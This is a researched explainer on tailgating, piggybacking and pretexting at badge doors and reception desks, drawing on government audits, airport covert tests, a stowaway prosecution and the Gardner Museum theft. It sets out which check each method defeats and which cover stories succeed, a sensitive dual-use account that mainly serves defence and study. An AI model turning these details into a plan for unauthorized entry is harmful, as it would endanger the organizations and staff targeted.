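# Tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting past reception desks and guards

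## What do tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting mean?

Tailgating, piggybacking and pretexting are ways of getting into a guarded building without breaking anything. In tailgating, the intruder walks in behind an employee. In piggybacking, the intruder gets an employee to hold a door. In pretexting, the intruder gives the front desk a false account of who they are and why they have come. Security specialists class all three as social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. The subject is popular, but research on it is thin. Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu (2022), in *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace*, found that most studies of such attacks on physical premises rely on anecdotes, and that there are few quantitative experiments. Loose use of terms also makes the existing evidence harder to interpret.

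### The terms

In the strict sense, tailgating means entering behind an authorized person who does not notice or has not agreed. Piggybacking means entering with the knowing help of an authorized person, such as an employee who holds the door. The employee knows they are letting somebody in, but usually believes that person has a right to be there.

Many sources do not distinguish tailgating from piggybacking. TechTarget's *What is tailgating (piggybacking)?*, a trade-press definition, treats them as synonyms. According to Benecki (2023), in *‘Piggybacking’ can open doors to security problems*, the US Defense Department uses "piggybacking" both when an employee holds the door for someone without a card and when a stranger catches a closing door unseen. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors and security managers, uses "tailgating" even when a person with full hands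 asks an employee to let them in.

Tailgating and piggybacking both let two people in on one card, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Telling employees to look behind them may help against a follower they hadn't noticed, but it can't help when an employee sees the person and holds the door anyway. The distinction also matters for statistics. If a source counts both as "tailgating", its figure doesn't show how many employees knowingly let a stranger in.

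Pretexting means gaining entry or help by giving a false identity or a false reason for being there. The word also has an older use that doesn't involve buildings. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues recount a scandal at the computer company HP, whose security department hired an outside investigator to find out who was leaking board discussions to the press. The investigator obtained phone records from telephone companies by impersonating board members and journalists, and the affair led to a 2006 US law against getting phone records by such deception. Like ISACA, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues treat impersonation (taking on a persona) as separate from pretexting (inventing a scenario). The two are hard to separate at a front desk, because a visitor who falsely claims to be a technician with a repair to do gives both a false identity and a false reason, and a call to the right person would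 expose both.

### An ordinary office building

A typical office building might have a lobby open to the street, with a receptionist at a desk facing the entrance and a guard nearby. A badge door separates the lobby from the offices. A restricted room among the offices has its own badge reader, and only a few employees may enter it.

The US standards agency NIST divides a site in much the same way. Its *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, which cover the smart cards that federal employees carry, describe three nested areas. People can often enter a "Controlled" area by showing that they work for the organization. A "Limited" area usually admits people by role, and an "Exclusion" area admits only named individuals. These areas call for at least one, two and three authentication factors respectively. A factor is something the person has (a card), knows (a PIN) or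 is (a fingerprint). In the example building, the offices are a Controlled area, and the restricted room is Limited or Exclusion depending on what the owner keeps there.

The area behind a reception desk might hold payroll servers or, at an AI company, machines that store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. An intruder might want the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote a report on protecting weights for RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct lines of attack and mentions a five-step scale of security levels for AI developers. Most of the public discussion concerns hacking, but VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* includes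 unauthorized physical access among the report's routes of attack, and a RAND list of safeguards includes badge systems, guards and surveillance.

### What each point checks

When an employee presents a card to the badge reader, the system first verifies that the card is genuine and current. It then compares the card's identifier with a list of people who have permission to pass, and releases the lock if it finds a match. NIST separates these steps because a valid card establishes identity but does not confer a right to enter. None of the steps checks how many people walk through before the door closes. The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, lists "anti-tailgating", which stops two people passing on one credential, as a design feature that a buyer has to consider separately.

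Letting an intruder through an outer door can weaken security at an inner one. Suppose the badge door requires a card and the restricted room requires a fingerprint. The building can count these as two-factor authentication for the room only if everyone who reaches the room used a card at the badge door. An intruder who followed an employee in from the lobby would face only the fingerprint check. NIST therefore allows the two checks to be combined only with some protection against tailgating and piggybacking, such as turnstiles or gates that admit one person per authentication, or a system that keeps anyone without a recent record at the badge door out of the room.

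Machines have an advantage here because, according to the NPSA guide, they "cannot be distracted, suborned, persuaded or threatened". But the guide also says they need human help with visitors, deliveries, breakdowns and emergencies. This is why the building has a reception desk, staffed by people who can be persuaded.

A receptionist checks the visitor's story. ProtectUK, a British police guidance site, describes reception as the place where staff can check credentials and book visitors in. Its guidance is that each visitor should have a legitimate reason to be there and a sponsor inside the organization. NPSA asks for a nominated host, a prior appointment and an identity check before an escorted visitor gets a pass, and the pass does not unlock any doors. For temporary contractors, it asks the host organization to verify the business need and the contractor's link to their employer.

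The value of such a check depends on where the confirmation comes from. Independent verification means checking a visitor's claim through a contact or record that the visitor did not supply. A receptionist who calls the number on the visitor's own paperwork learns only that the visitor's story is consistent. *Facility Access Control* (2020), guidance from the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for nonmilitary US federal buildings, includes an option that requires no identity document. The guard finds the visitor's name in an appointment book and calls the contact at the agency, who arranges access and an escort (an authorized employee who stays with the visitor throughout the visit). A stranger without an appointment would fail this check even with convincing identity papers.

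A guard's check of a document or a face is weaker than it looks. According to the Interagency Security Committee, examining identity documents is useful when the agency does something with the result, such as matching the name against a list of people it expects or wants to keep out. A driver's license that nobody compares with a list shows who the visitor is, but not whether they should be let in. NIST says that inspecting a federal card by eye gives "LITTLE or NO" confidence in the holder's identity, and that agencies should avoid relying on it where another method is practical. NIST adds that a trained guard who examines the card closely will probably spot a fake, but guards may give it only a cursory glance. Many guards also screen bags for weapons, which doesn't establish a visitor's identity or purpose.

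Colleagues check all day whether people seem to belong, mostly without thinking of it as security, by noticing an unfamiliar face or a missing badge. The formal version is a challenge, which means asking an unfamiliar person to show a badge or explain their presence. ProtectUK wants staff to feel able to challenge anyone who enters an area without the correct pass. But Mark Banks, a law enforcement manager at the US Defense Logistics Agency whom Benecki interviewed, tells employees to avoid a confrontation and call the police if they find someone without either a card or a visitor's pass and escort.

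Of the four checks, this last one has the most legitimate exceptions. The Interagency Security Committee's lightest category of escorting covers new hires who do not yet have card access to their work area, and cleared staff visiting from other agencies whose cards do not open the local doors. An employee who assumes that a stranger without a working badge is a colleague in their first week will usually be right.

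The three methods defeat these checks in different ways.

| Method | Check it defeats | How the intruder gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | The badge reader | The employee's card is valid, and nothing limits the opening to one person |
| Piggybacking | The badge reader and the colleague's judgment | The employee's card is valid, and the employee has decided that the stranger belongs |
| Pretexting | The receptionist's or guard's check of a story or document | The claim is plausible, and nobody confirms it independently |

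Real intrusions mix these techniques. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a typical case in which a person posing as a delivery worker asks an employee to hold the door or follows the employee in unnoticed. They call both versions tailgating. Strictly, the first is pretexting followed by piggybacking, because the intruder uses a false identity to persuade the employee, whose card opens the door. In the example building, an intruder who gets past the badge door in any of these ways faces only the check by employees before reaching the restricted room.

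### What falls outside the terms

Forced entry means getting past a wall, door or lock by force. NPSA's *Perimeters and checkpoints* lists physical attack as a separate hazard at access points and refers readers to other standards for how well parts of a building resist it.

Copied badges are easier to confuse with tailgating, since both get an intruder through a badge door. With a copied badge, the system accepts a card it should have rejected, whereas in tailgating it correctly accepts a real card and a second person walks through. Better cards therefore help against copying but not against tailgating. NIST explains that someone who secretly reads a federal card can copy some of its data but not its secret keys, so the copy fails wherever the reader tests for those keys. ISACA also separates badge cloning from tailgating, grouping it with lockpicking as technical bypass. Showing a forged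 card to a guard is pretexting, because no reader is involved and the card supports a false identity.

Crimes by real employees also differ, because the employee's card, face and reason for being there are all genuine. Vetting and monitoring have to address these crimes. An employee who deliberately brings in an accomplice is a borderline case. At the door this looks exactly like piggybacking, and the NPSA guide warns that automatic systems alone cannot prevent it.

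### Covert tests, penetration tests and success rates

Nearly all the numbers on these methods come from people who had permission to try them. In a covert test, investigators try to get in, or to get something in, without the staff on duty knowing they are being tested. Government Executive (2025), a news outlet that covers US federal agencies, uses the term this way in its report on a bill to standardize how the Federal Protective Service collects and analyzes the results of such tests on its contract guards. The House passed the bill 402 to 0. Because the tests are meant to measure how staff perform, testers have reason to keep the task the same each time. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), an audit for Congress, describes investigators who carried one of three prohibited items in a bag on every attempt.

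A physical penetration test is an authorized attempt to enter a building, commissioned by its owner to find weaknesses. The receptionist and guard may not know about it. If one way in fails, the testers try another. The client decides how much information they get. In what ISACA calls a "black box" test, the team gets little more than an address. In a "white box" test, it gets building layouts and known vulnerabilities, and a "gray box" test falls in between. ISACA notes that testers are more likely to succeed when they are told more, so equally skilled teams could report quite different results.

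A success rate is the number of successful entries divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a team tries the example building's badge door ten times in a week and gets through three times. Its success rate is 30 percent per attempt but 100 percent per engagement, since the client hired the team once and the team got in. GAO ran 27 tests at 14 federal buildings, and guards missed the item in 13 of them, or 48 percent of attempts. Those misses could have occurred at as many as 13 of the buildings or at far fewer. The tests also measured whether guards found an object in a bag, which is different from whether they would admit a stranger with a false reason to be there.

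## How does following someone through a badge door work, and how often does it succeed?

Following someone through a badge door takes no skill with locks or computers, because the card reader checks the badge but not how many people go through. US government investigators ran the most detailed published tests of this at eight airports in 1998 and 1999, and got in on 71 of the 75 attempts in which they followed employees. The tests are old and airports differ from offices, but ordinary badge doors still have the same weakness.

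### One card, two people

In the example building, an employee holds a valid card to the reader beside the badge door, and the lock releases for a few seconds. The employee walks through, and a mechanical closer swings the door shut slowly enough that it doesn't hit someone carrying a box. A second person who arrives before the door latches can walk in without using the reader. The door then locks again, and the system logs one entry with the card number, the door and the time, just as it would if the employee had come in alone.

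The log can also show someone as present who never came in. *Mobile Access Control System Based on RFID Tags And Facial Information* (2021) lists tailgating alongside "buddy badging", in which one person presents two cards and enters alone. In both cases the log records cards, not people, so a company that uses it to work out who was in the building on the night of a theft may get the wrong answer.

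A basic badge door also doesn't use earlier requests to decide whether to open. *Access Control Synthesis for Physical Spaces* (2016), a formal study of rules for electronic locks, assumes that each request contains everything the lock needs. Under that assumption, the restricted room in the example building will open for any card on its list, even if the system has no record of that card coming through the badge door. Systems commonly add some memory by tracking how long a door has been open or where each card was last used.

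### What alarms and anti-passback rules catch

A door-held-open alarm uses a sensor in the frame to detect whether the door is shut, and sounds if it stays open past a set limit. If the limit in the example building is 30 seconds, the alarm will catch a door wedged open for a delivery or held for a long line of colleagues. It will miss someone following two steps behind an employee, because two people can get through a door in well under ten seconds. A shorter limit doesn't solve the problem, since one employee with a loaded trolley may need more time than two people walking briskly. Many systems have a second alarm for doors opened without a card, but it won't sound either, because the employee used one.

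Somebody also has to respond when a door alarm goes off. During the airport tests, investigators set off 25 emergency exit alarms, and security staff never responded to 10 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*. A door that has stayed open a little too long is less serious than an opened emergency exit, so there is no obvious reason to expect staff to respond to it more reliably.

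Under an anti-passback rule, the system records whether each card is inside or outside, and refuses entry to a card that has no recorded exit since its last entry. The rule is named after the trick it was meant to stop, in which an employee goes in and passes the card back to a friend. It only works if people present their cards on the way out as well as on the way in.

The rule also catches some followers. If an employee walks in behind a colleague without presenting a card, the system still lists that employee as outside. When the employee later presents a card to the exit reader, the system has no matching entry and can refuse or report the exit. This gives honest employees a reason to present their own cards even when somebody is holding the door.

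*A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) describes a staged test in a university building that left such a trace. Two colleagues entered together late in the evening on the first one's card, which also got them both to the lifts and onto his floor. The second colleague, who played the attacker, then took the stairs to another floor and used a passcode to get into a third person's office. The attacker had planned to leave on the first colleague's card too, but the first colleague had already gone, so the attacker had to use his own. The log therefore contained exits by someone who had apparently never come in. This was piggybacking as defined here, because the first colleague knew he was letting the other in.

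The attacker left that trace only because he had his own card and needed to use it. An outsider with no card has no status for the system to check, so the anti-passback rule is not triggered if he follows an employee out or leaves through a door that opens freely from the inside. The rule is better at catching employees who skip the reader than at catching strangers.

### Finding followers in the log

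The same reasoning can identify past tailgating in stored records. In the example building, nobody can reach the restricted room without first passing the badge door. If an employee's card opens the restricted room at ten o'clock but the log has no entry for that card at the badge door, the employee probably followed someone else through that door. In *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating* (2019), Cheh, Thakore and colleagues applied inferences based on such physical constraints to a railway station's card records and found 3,999 instances of tailgating in 17 months. They supported their findings by observing people's movements in a station.

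That is nearly eight instances a day in one station. It is probably an undercount, since Cheh and colleagues point out that some movements leave no trace in card records. They dealt with this by adding other physical data about whether people were present in a space. The figure also isn't a success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried to get in without a card and failed.

We also can't learn much about intruders from the 3,999 instances. This kind of inference only works for people who use a card somewhere, so most of the people it finds are presumably staff who followed a colleague through a door. If staff do this several times a day and an intruder does it once a year, nearly all the alerts a security team gets will be about staff, and the intruder may not trigger one.

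Two other methods that analyze access logs have much the same limit, because they need a trail of card use and a stranger who follows employees through every door won't leave one. *Tailgating detection*, a 2015 US patent by Jerhotova and Guralnik, describes software that builds a statistical model from past access records and reports sequences that look like tailgating. *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs*, by Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), uses door records to look for employees who mean harm.

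To detect a stranger who follows someone in, the system has to count people as well as card readings. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) describes one way to do this with equipment many buildings already have. A security camera inside the room faces the door, and software tracks each person's position relative to the door and checks their movements against the door's card records. If two people come in on one card reading, the second is a possible tailgater, whether or not they own a card. This improves on the log alone, but the alert comes when the person is already inside, and a guard still has to find them. Turnstiles and security vestibules are instead designed to limit each passage to one person. *A look at feet* (2018) describes the ceiling cameras these systems use to spot a second person, and an alternative that senses people electrically.

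### The airport tests of 1998 and 1999

The best figures come from tests in which people followed employees on purpose, because a success rate can't be calculated from logs. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General ran tests at eight major airports from December 1998 to April 1999. Investigators tried to enter secure areas, which the office defined as places where everyone has to display airport identification. *Aviation Security* (Stefani, 2000), testimony to Congress by the office's head of auditing, reports that they succeeded in 117 of 173 attempts overall, or 68 percent.

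The success rate varied widely by route. The table uses figures the Los Angeles Times took from the censored public version of the audit. The row for other routes is the total minus the first two rows.

| Route | Attempts | Successful entries | Success rate per attempt | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following employees | 75 | 71 | 95% | 87 to 98% |
| Vehicle gates | 43 | 7 | 16% | 8 to 30% |
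| Other routes | 55 | 39 | 71% | 58 to 81% |
| All routes | 173 | 117 | 68% | 60 to 74% |

The confidence interval is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, given the number of attempts. For following employees it runs from about 87 to 98 percent, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the high figure. But the calculation treats the 75 attempts as independent, and they weren't entirely. They took place at eight airports, and auditors at the same airport would have faced the same doors, rules and habits, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. The interval also doesn't account for how the auditors picked the airports and doors.

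Following employees raised the overall success rate considerably. The investigators succeeded in 46 of their 98 other attempts, or 47 percent. The other routes included unguarded elevators, jet bridges and cargo buildings.

Vehicle gates did far better than doors, most likely because a gate guard's job is to stop each arrival, while an employee walking through a door has other work to do. The Inspector General's mention of investigators driving through unguarded gates fits this explanation. But it can't be the full explanation, because a car is also harder to overlook than a person on foot, and a driver can't slip through a closing gate as easily as a pedestrian can through a door.

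The figure of 71 out of 75 covers both tailgating and piggybacking. The Los Angeles Times calls the method "piggybacking", but it doesn't report how many employees knew that someone was behind them. Stefani blames employees for not making sure that the door had closed and for not challenging investigators who followed them in. An employee who didn't check the door may never have looked back, but one who didn't challenge an investigator could have seen them and kept walking.

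The investigators also tested what happened after they got in. They boarded aircraft 117 times, on planes belonging to 35 airlines. Stefani notes that it is a coincidence that this number matches the number of successful entries. Some entries led to no boarding, and others led to several. The boardings ended in four ways:

- In 43, nobody was on board to challenge the investigators.
- In 43, staff were on board but did not challenge them.
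- In 13, nobody challenged them for at least three minutes.
- In 18, staff challenged them within three minutes.

Staff were therefore present for 74 boardings, and challenged the investigators within three minutes in 18 of them, or 24 percent. In 12 boardings, the investigators were seated and ready for departure when they ended the test. The figures may somewhat understate how likely staff were to challenge an intruder. Stefani says investigators didn't have to stay on board for any set time, so some may have left before anyone had much chance to speak to them.

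These boardings are the audit's closest equivalent to colleagues checking a stranger in an office. Employees on the aircraft usually didn't question the stranger in front of them, at least not quickly.

*Airport Access Control* (1999), the audit's short official summary, blames airports and airlines for not putting access procedures into practice, employees for not meeting their responsibilities, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airport security at the time, for weak oversight and policies. Stefani puts more weight on employees and calls the human element the main weakness. By that account, most of the entries that led to a boarding would have failed if employees had closed doors behind them, challenged followers, or controlled cargo buildings and vehicle gates.

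The airports agreed that people were the problem. AviationPros' *Security Response*, a statement from the industry's side, said that the existing technology had been "proven effective at preventing access" and that training and compliance now had to improve. That claim is hard to reconcile with 71 entries in 75 attempts. The card readers may well have rejected every bad card, but if a door lets in anyone who walks closely behind an employee, it controls access only as well as the employee does.

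The FAA's own testers, like the Inspector General's team, were able to get into secure areas. They succeeded on 56 percent of attempts in the spring of 1999, and less often in later rounds.

### What carries over to offices

Tailgating works the same way in the example building as in the airport tests. In both places, an employee has to notice a second person at the door and do something about it. Both kinds of workplace also have rules about displaying badges, and employees who are busy with something else when they reach the door.

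The 95 percent figure from the airport tests doesn't transfer easily to offices. A large airport has many employers, including airlines, foreign carriers, shops and contractors, so employees often see unfamiliar people who are allowed to be there. A corporate campus with thousands of employees is similar, but a stranger stands out in an office of 30 people. Airport workers had also been told that challenging strangers was part of their duties, and the safety of passengers gave them a strong reason to take it seriously. Many office workers have had neither the instruction nor the reason. The first difference makes following someone in easier at an airport than in a small office, while the second makes it harder, and the airport tests don't show which matters more. The figure is evidence that following employees can work nearly every time in a large, busy workplace, but it isn't a sound basis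 for estimating the risk at a particular office.

The tests are also limited by their age, since they took place before the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the United States rebuilt its airport security. Mead (2003), in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*, called security "noticeably and demonstrably much tighter" than before. Mead was the Inspector General whose office had run the airport tests, and so had no obvious motive to overstate the improvement. But most of the improvements in the statement concern passenger and bag screening, air marshals and cockpit doors, which would not stop someone from following an employee through a staff door. Mead also warned that vigilance can fade as time passes after an attack.

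Newer tests exist, but their results aren't public. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport security after 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General now audits the agency. The office's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Secured Airport Areas* (2012) reports weaknesses but withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. The office's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) also reports weaknesses and withholds the details.

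In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, Bumgardner (2019) told Congress that the second round covered nine airports and found both human and procedural weaknesses at access points. TSA had accepted all six resulting recommendations, but all six were still open four months after the report came out, so the problem had not gone away by 2019. Only people with access to the classified reports can know whether investigators were still getting in on most attempts or only a few.

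### A ticketless flight from New York to Paris

On November 26, 2024, Svetlana Dali flew from New York to Paris without a ticket, boarding pass or passport. The case is unusually well documented because the government prosecuted her and played the airport's security footage in court. Dali moved with groups of people who had a right to pass, and so got past staff who were checking people one at a time. Her method exploited much the same weakness as following someone through a badge door.

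According to *United States of America against Svetlana Dali*, an FBI agent's sworn complaint (Crystal, 2024), Dali reached the terminal at Kennedy airport at about 8:13 p.m. At 8:24 she tried to join the line for the security checkpoint, but a TSA official turned her away because she had no boarding pass. At 8:29 she went in through a lane for airline employees, where a large flight crew hid her from view. TSA then screened her along with the ticketed passengers. The screening is designed to find dangerous objects, and it gave nobody a reason to ask whether she had a ticket.

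The first check turned her away, but it delayed her by only five minutes. She succeeded on one of two attempts at the checkpoint line. That rate makes the defenders look better than they were, because she faced no penalty for being turned away and could look for another way in. An office has the same problem if a receptionist sends a stranger away and doesn't tell the guard or the employees at the other doors.

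According to Crystal, airline staff at the gate were busy helping passengers and didn't stop her or ask for a boarding pass. She boarded at about 10:03, and the plane left at 10:37. Courthouse News' *Airplane stowaway found guilty in NYC* (2025) adds that the footage showed her slipping between two groups of passengers and bypassing the face scanners on either side of the jetway entrance. The scanners could only check people who stepped up to them, so, like a badge reader, they needed something or someone else to stop people from walking past.

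Dali spent most of the flight in a lavatory and let the flight attendants believe she was ill. They brought her water and ginger ale. Before landing, an attendant insisted that she take a seat, and the crew discovered that she didn't have one. She gave them two false names, according to Courthouse News' *Paris stowaway gets time served but won't fly free* (2025). The crew finally caught her by comparing the people on board with the seats assigned to them. A camera that counts people at a badge door makes a similar comparison, but it can do so within seconds rather than after most of an Atlantic crossing.

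One case isn't enough to establish a success rate, and the public mostly hears about stowaways who get caught. Dali's record suggests that she had failed before. In February 2024, staff at Miami's airport found her hiding in a bathroom in a secure area, and the authorities took her fingerprints and let her go. Two days before the Paris flight, she got into a secure departures area at an airport in Connecticut. Prosecutors called these episodes "calculated trial runs". Her lawyer described her as desperate, and told the jury that nobody at Kennedy had stopped her and that it "never should have worked". The prosecutors and her lawyer disagreed about her state of mind, but agreed that she got past several sets of staff without force, forged papers or inside help.

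A jury convicted her in May 2025 after deliberating for less than an hour. In July the judge sentenced her to time served, about seven months, and a year of supervised release. Connecticut sought her extradition on charges from the earlier incident there. In February 2026 Italian authorities arrested her at Milan's Malpensa airport. According to Bloomberg Law's *Convicted Stowaway Arrested Again Following Flight to Milan* (2026), she had boarded a United Airlines flight at Newark, again without a ticket.

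## How does a cover story get a stranger past a reception desk or guard?

A cover story gets a stranger past a reception desk or guard when the person there accepts it without checking it against an independent source. The story can be simple. In 1990, two thieves got into a Boston museum by claiming to be police officers responding to a disturbance. In 2013, a man got into the back office of a London bank branch by saying he had come to fix the computers. One phone call to the right place would have exposed either lie.

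Pretexting can work even on receptionists and guards because their job includes letting strangers in as well as stopping them, and nearly all the strangers they let in are honest.

### Why the desk often has nothing to check

Suppose the example building gets 100 visitors on each of 250 working days a year, and one of those 25,000 visitors is an intruder. A receptionist who believes everybody will be right 24,999 times, but one who goes by instinct and wrongly turns away 1 percent of honest visitors will turn away about 250 people a year and may still miss the intruder. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues similarly describe the target's task as spotting attacks without raising too many false alarms. Believing visitors is a sensible habit for a receptionist. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article from a British center for research on security threats, explains that such rules of thumb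 usually work well, and that offenders exploit the cases where they don't.

A receptionist who checks every visitor doesn't have to rely on instinct, but the checks take time. If each one is a two-minute phone call, 100 visitors will take three hours and 20 minutes of the receptionist's day. An appointment book moves most of that work to the employees who invite the visitors. However, it lists only expected visitors, and many honest people turn up without an entry. A good cover story explains why the visitor isn't in the book.

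Psychological research offers a reason why receptionists rarely examine such a story. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues use the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people process a message either quickly, by rules of thumb, or slowly and analytically. People are more likely to process a message quickly when they trust the speaker and slowly when they are suspicious. But they usually become suspicious only after noticing an inconsistency, and an intruder can prepare a consistent story. Staying alert for inconsistencies is also tiring, and nobody can keep it up for a whole shift. A check that the receptionist makes for every visitor doesn't depend on suspicion.

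The receptionist also needs independent evidence to check the story against. A visitor may arrive with a uniform, a letter, a manager's name and a number to call, but these all come from the visitor, so they can only show that the story is consistent. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe how attackers collect details that may seem like inside knowledge, such as a manager's name, from websites, social media and even the trash before they build a story around them.

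Turning an intruder away doesn't necessarily end the attempt. *Illusion of Presence* (Khan, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a classification of in-person deception, argues that failure usually has immediate and serious consequences for the intruder, who gets no chance to revise the plan. That is true only if staff do more than refuse entry, as Svetlana Dali's five-minute delay at Kennedy airport shows. A false technician whom a receptionist sends away to fetch his paperwork has lost very little and now knows what the receptionist wants to see.

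### Contractors, couriers, new hires and officials

Khan and colleagues divide the roles intruders play into authority figures, such as managers and auditors, and ordinary workers, such as technicians and delivery staff. The four roles below come from both groups. Someone who really held any of these roles would have a reason to come to the desk without an appointment, and a different record would expose an impostor in each.

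Posing as a contractor is plausible because buildings always need repairs and few employees know the technicians who do them. It also gives the intruder a reason to enter equipment rooms that other visitors never see. The receptionist doesn't have the work order, which is kept by the department that ordered the work, but can expose a false contractor by looking up the person responsible for the equipment in the company's own directory, calling them, and asking whether they ordered this visit from a supplier the company already uses.

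The first half of that question, whether something is broken, isn't enough on its own, because Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe attackers who cause a fault and then offer to repair it. In one version, the attacker leaves business cards behind, and the victim calls for help. An employee would then honestly confirm ordering the visit, and only the second half of the question would reveal that the company had never dealt with this supplier.

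Couriers come several times a day, often a different person each time, and stay for a minute or two. Receptionists seldom have a list of expected parcels, and the recipient may not know when one will arrive. But the receptionist does not need a list, because an honest courier rarely has to go past the lobby. The receptionist can look up the recipient in the directory, call them, and ask them to come down for the parcel. An intruder who brought a real parcel for a real employee would still be outside the badge door after handing it over.

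Claiming to be a new hire explains almost everything that would otherwise look odd about a stranger in an office. New hires don't know the way, don't recognize anybody and may have a badge that doesn't work yet. The desk may receive the personnel department's list of new hires late or never, though a call to that department would settle the matter. Without that call, the stranger benefits from what Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues call commonality, meaning that someone who seems to belong to a group inherits the trust its members give each other.

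The trust a cover story creates can also help an intruder do more than get in. *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015) describes a test in which the tester wanted passwords rather than entry. In one of the planned cover stories, the tester was a new employee in the IT department. The plan also called for IT staff to ask anyone who had disclosed sensitive information to change their password afterward.

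Someone posing as an official has the best excuse for not being in the appointment book, because inspectors and police officers often come unannounced on purpose. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues note that an authority figure can exploit the target's fear of what will happen if they don't comply, and a receptionist may well worry about obstructing an investigation. Any record of the visit would be at the official's agency, so the receptionist can check by looking up the agency's number and calling to ask whether it sent this person. US law punishes impersonating a federal officer with up to three years in prison, but that only deters people who expect to be caught. In 2000, congressional investigators used fake badges to try this role at federal buildings.

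### What 74 success stories can tell us

Much of what specialists believe about cover stories comes from people who used them. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tried to quantify such accounts in a University of Twente study, *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018). They took 74 scenarios from four books written by social engineers and split each one into steps, with each step being a single interaction between the offender and a target. A phone call before a visit and the conversation at the desk, for example, would be separate steps. For each step, they recorded which of six persuasion principles the offender used.

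The six principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They are authority (people tend not to question someone in charge), social proof (people do what others do), liking, commitment (people try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to), scarcity (people respond to short supply or limited time) and reciprocation (people return favors).

Bullée and colleagues found that offenders used authority considerably more often than any other principle of persuasion. According to *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022), a survey of the field, authority outweighed the other five principles combined, and reciprocation came third. The survey calls this the "effect" of authority, which is misleading because Bullée and colleagues counted how often offenders used each principle, and that can't show how well a principle works.

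The scenarios are also a biased sample, because they are all successes. Suppose social engineers make 100 attempts, using authority in 80 and something else in 20. If 20 of the authority attempts and 10 of the others succeed, authority appears in two-thirds of the successes, even though it works only half as often as the alternative (25 percent against 50 percent). A reader who saw only the successes would wrongly conclude that authority works better. The writers also chose which stories to tell in the four books, and had good reason to choose entertaining ones that made them look skillful. The study is useful for learning how social engineers say they work, but not for deciding which visitors a receptionist should worry about most.

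A second sample, of phone scams, has a different bias. In *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, Jones, Armstrong and colleagues coded 86 real examples from articles and videos. They searched for unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, but could only find calls that someone had thought interesting enough to publish. Authority again came first, appearing in 95.3 percent of the calls, partly because the coding was generous. Each principle had five to nine questions, and one "yes" was enough to count it as present, so a caller who merely claimed to be from a reputable institution counted as using authority.

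The two studies seem to disagree about how often offenders combine principles. Bullée and colleagues found that steps with a single principle were more common than steps with several, while Jones and colleagues found that almost half the calls used the same four principles together. The results probably differ because Jones and colleagues looked at whole phone calls, which give the offender many more opportunities to use a second principle than one step does, and because they grouped the principles into five broader categories.

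The callers said they came from a reputable outside institution and had a right to the information, and they rarely claimed authority over the victim. Jones and colleagues suggest that victims can check their own company's hierarchy more quickly and easily than an outside organization. If intruders reason the same way, a receptionist is more likely to meet a fake inspector or outside technician than a fake vice president. The callers also tended to say that the request was urgent rather than that they were in a hurry themselves, perhaps because this pressures the victim less openly.

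*Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) lists 38 mechanisms that could explain why a cover story works, from obedience to authority to the norm of helping others. To find out which of them matter, researchers would have to vary the cover story while holding everything else constant, and count how often each version fails. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) tested pretexts in a laboratory, but showed them to participants on a tablet. The authority pretext was a finance chief who urgently wanted a report opened, and the trust pretext was a notice about a Netflix account. Because the sender and the request changed along with the principle, any difference in results could come from the details of the story rather than the principle. Participants also didn't face a visitor who could answer questions or look offended, as a receptionist or guard would.

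### The Gardner Museum theft

At 1:24 a.m. on March 18, 1990, two men in police uniforms rang the buzzer at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston and said they had come about a disturbance. The night watchman, 23-year-old Richard Abath, pressed a button to let them in, according to *History's Biggest Art Heist* (2015). He then left the watch desk at their request, according to the museum's *The Theft*. The men handcuffed Abath and a second guard and tied them up in the basement. They left 81 minutes after arriving with 13 works of art, which nobody has recovered.

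Abath, the guard, pressed the button to let the visitors in before making a phone call. He later explained in KUNC's *Former Security Guard Reflects on What He Lost One Fateful Night* (2015), "They had hats, badges, they looked like cops, and I let them in." The visitors had supplied the hats, the badges and the report of a disturbance, and Abath had no record of his own that could confirm the disturbance.

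The outcome would have been different if Abath had followed the museum's training, which was to phone police headquarters first and confirm the officers' names and badge numbers. Kroger, who trained the overnight guards, described a stricter rule in *Jon-Paul Kroger* (Horan, 2018). He maintained that no guard he had trained would have had a reason to open the door after hours, even for the police. The guard was supposed to verify the officers by phone and then admit them only if they had a legitimate reason to come in. The second condition matters because a genuine officer may have come to the wrong building.

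The rule failed because one guard, Abath, could skip it while alone at a desk in the middle of the night. He would also have had little support in enforcing it. He described his colleagues as mostly older people or college students, none of them able to deal with real criminals.

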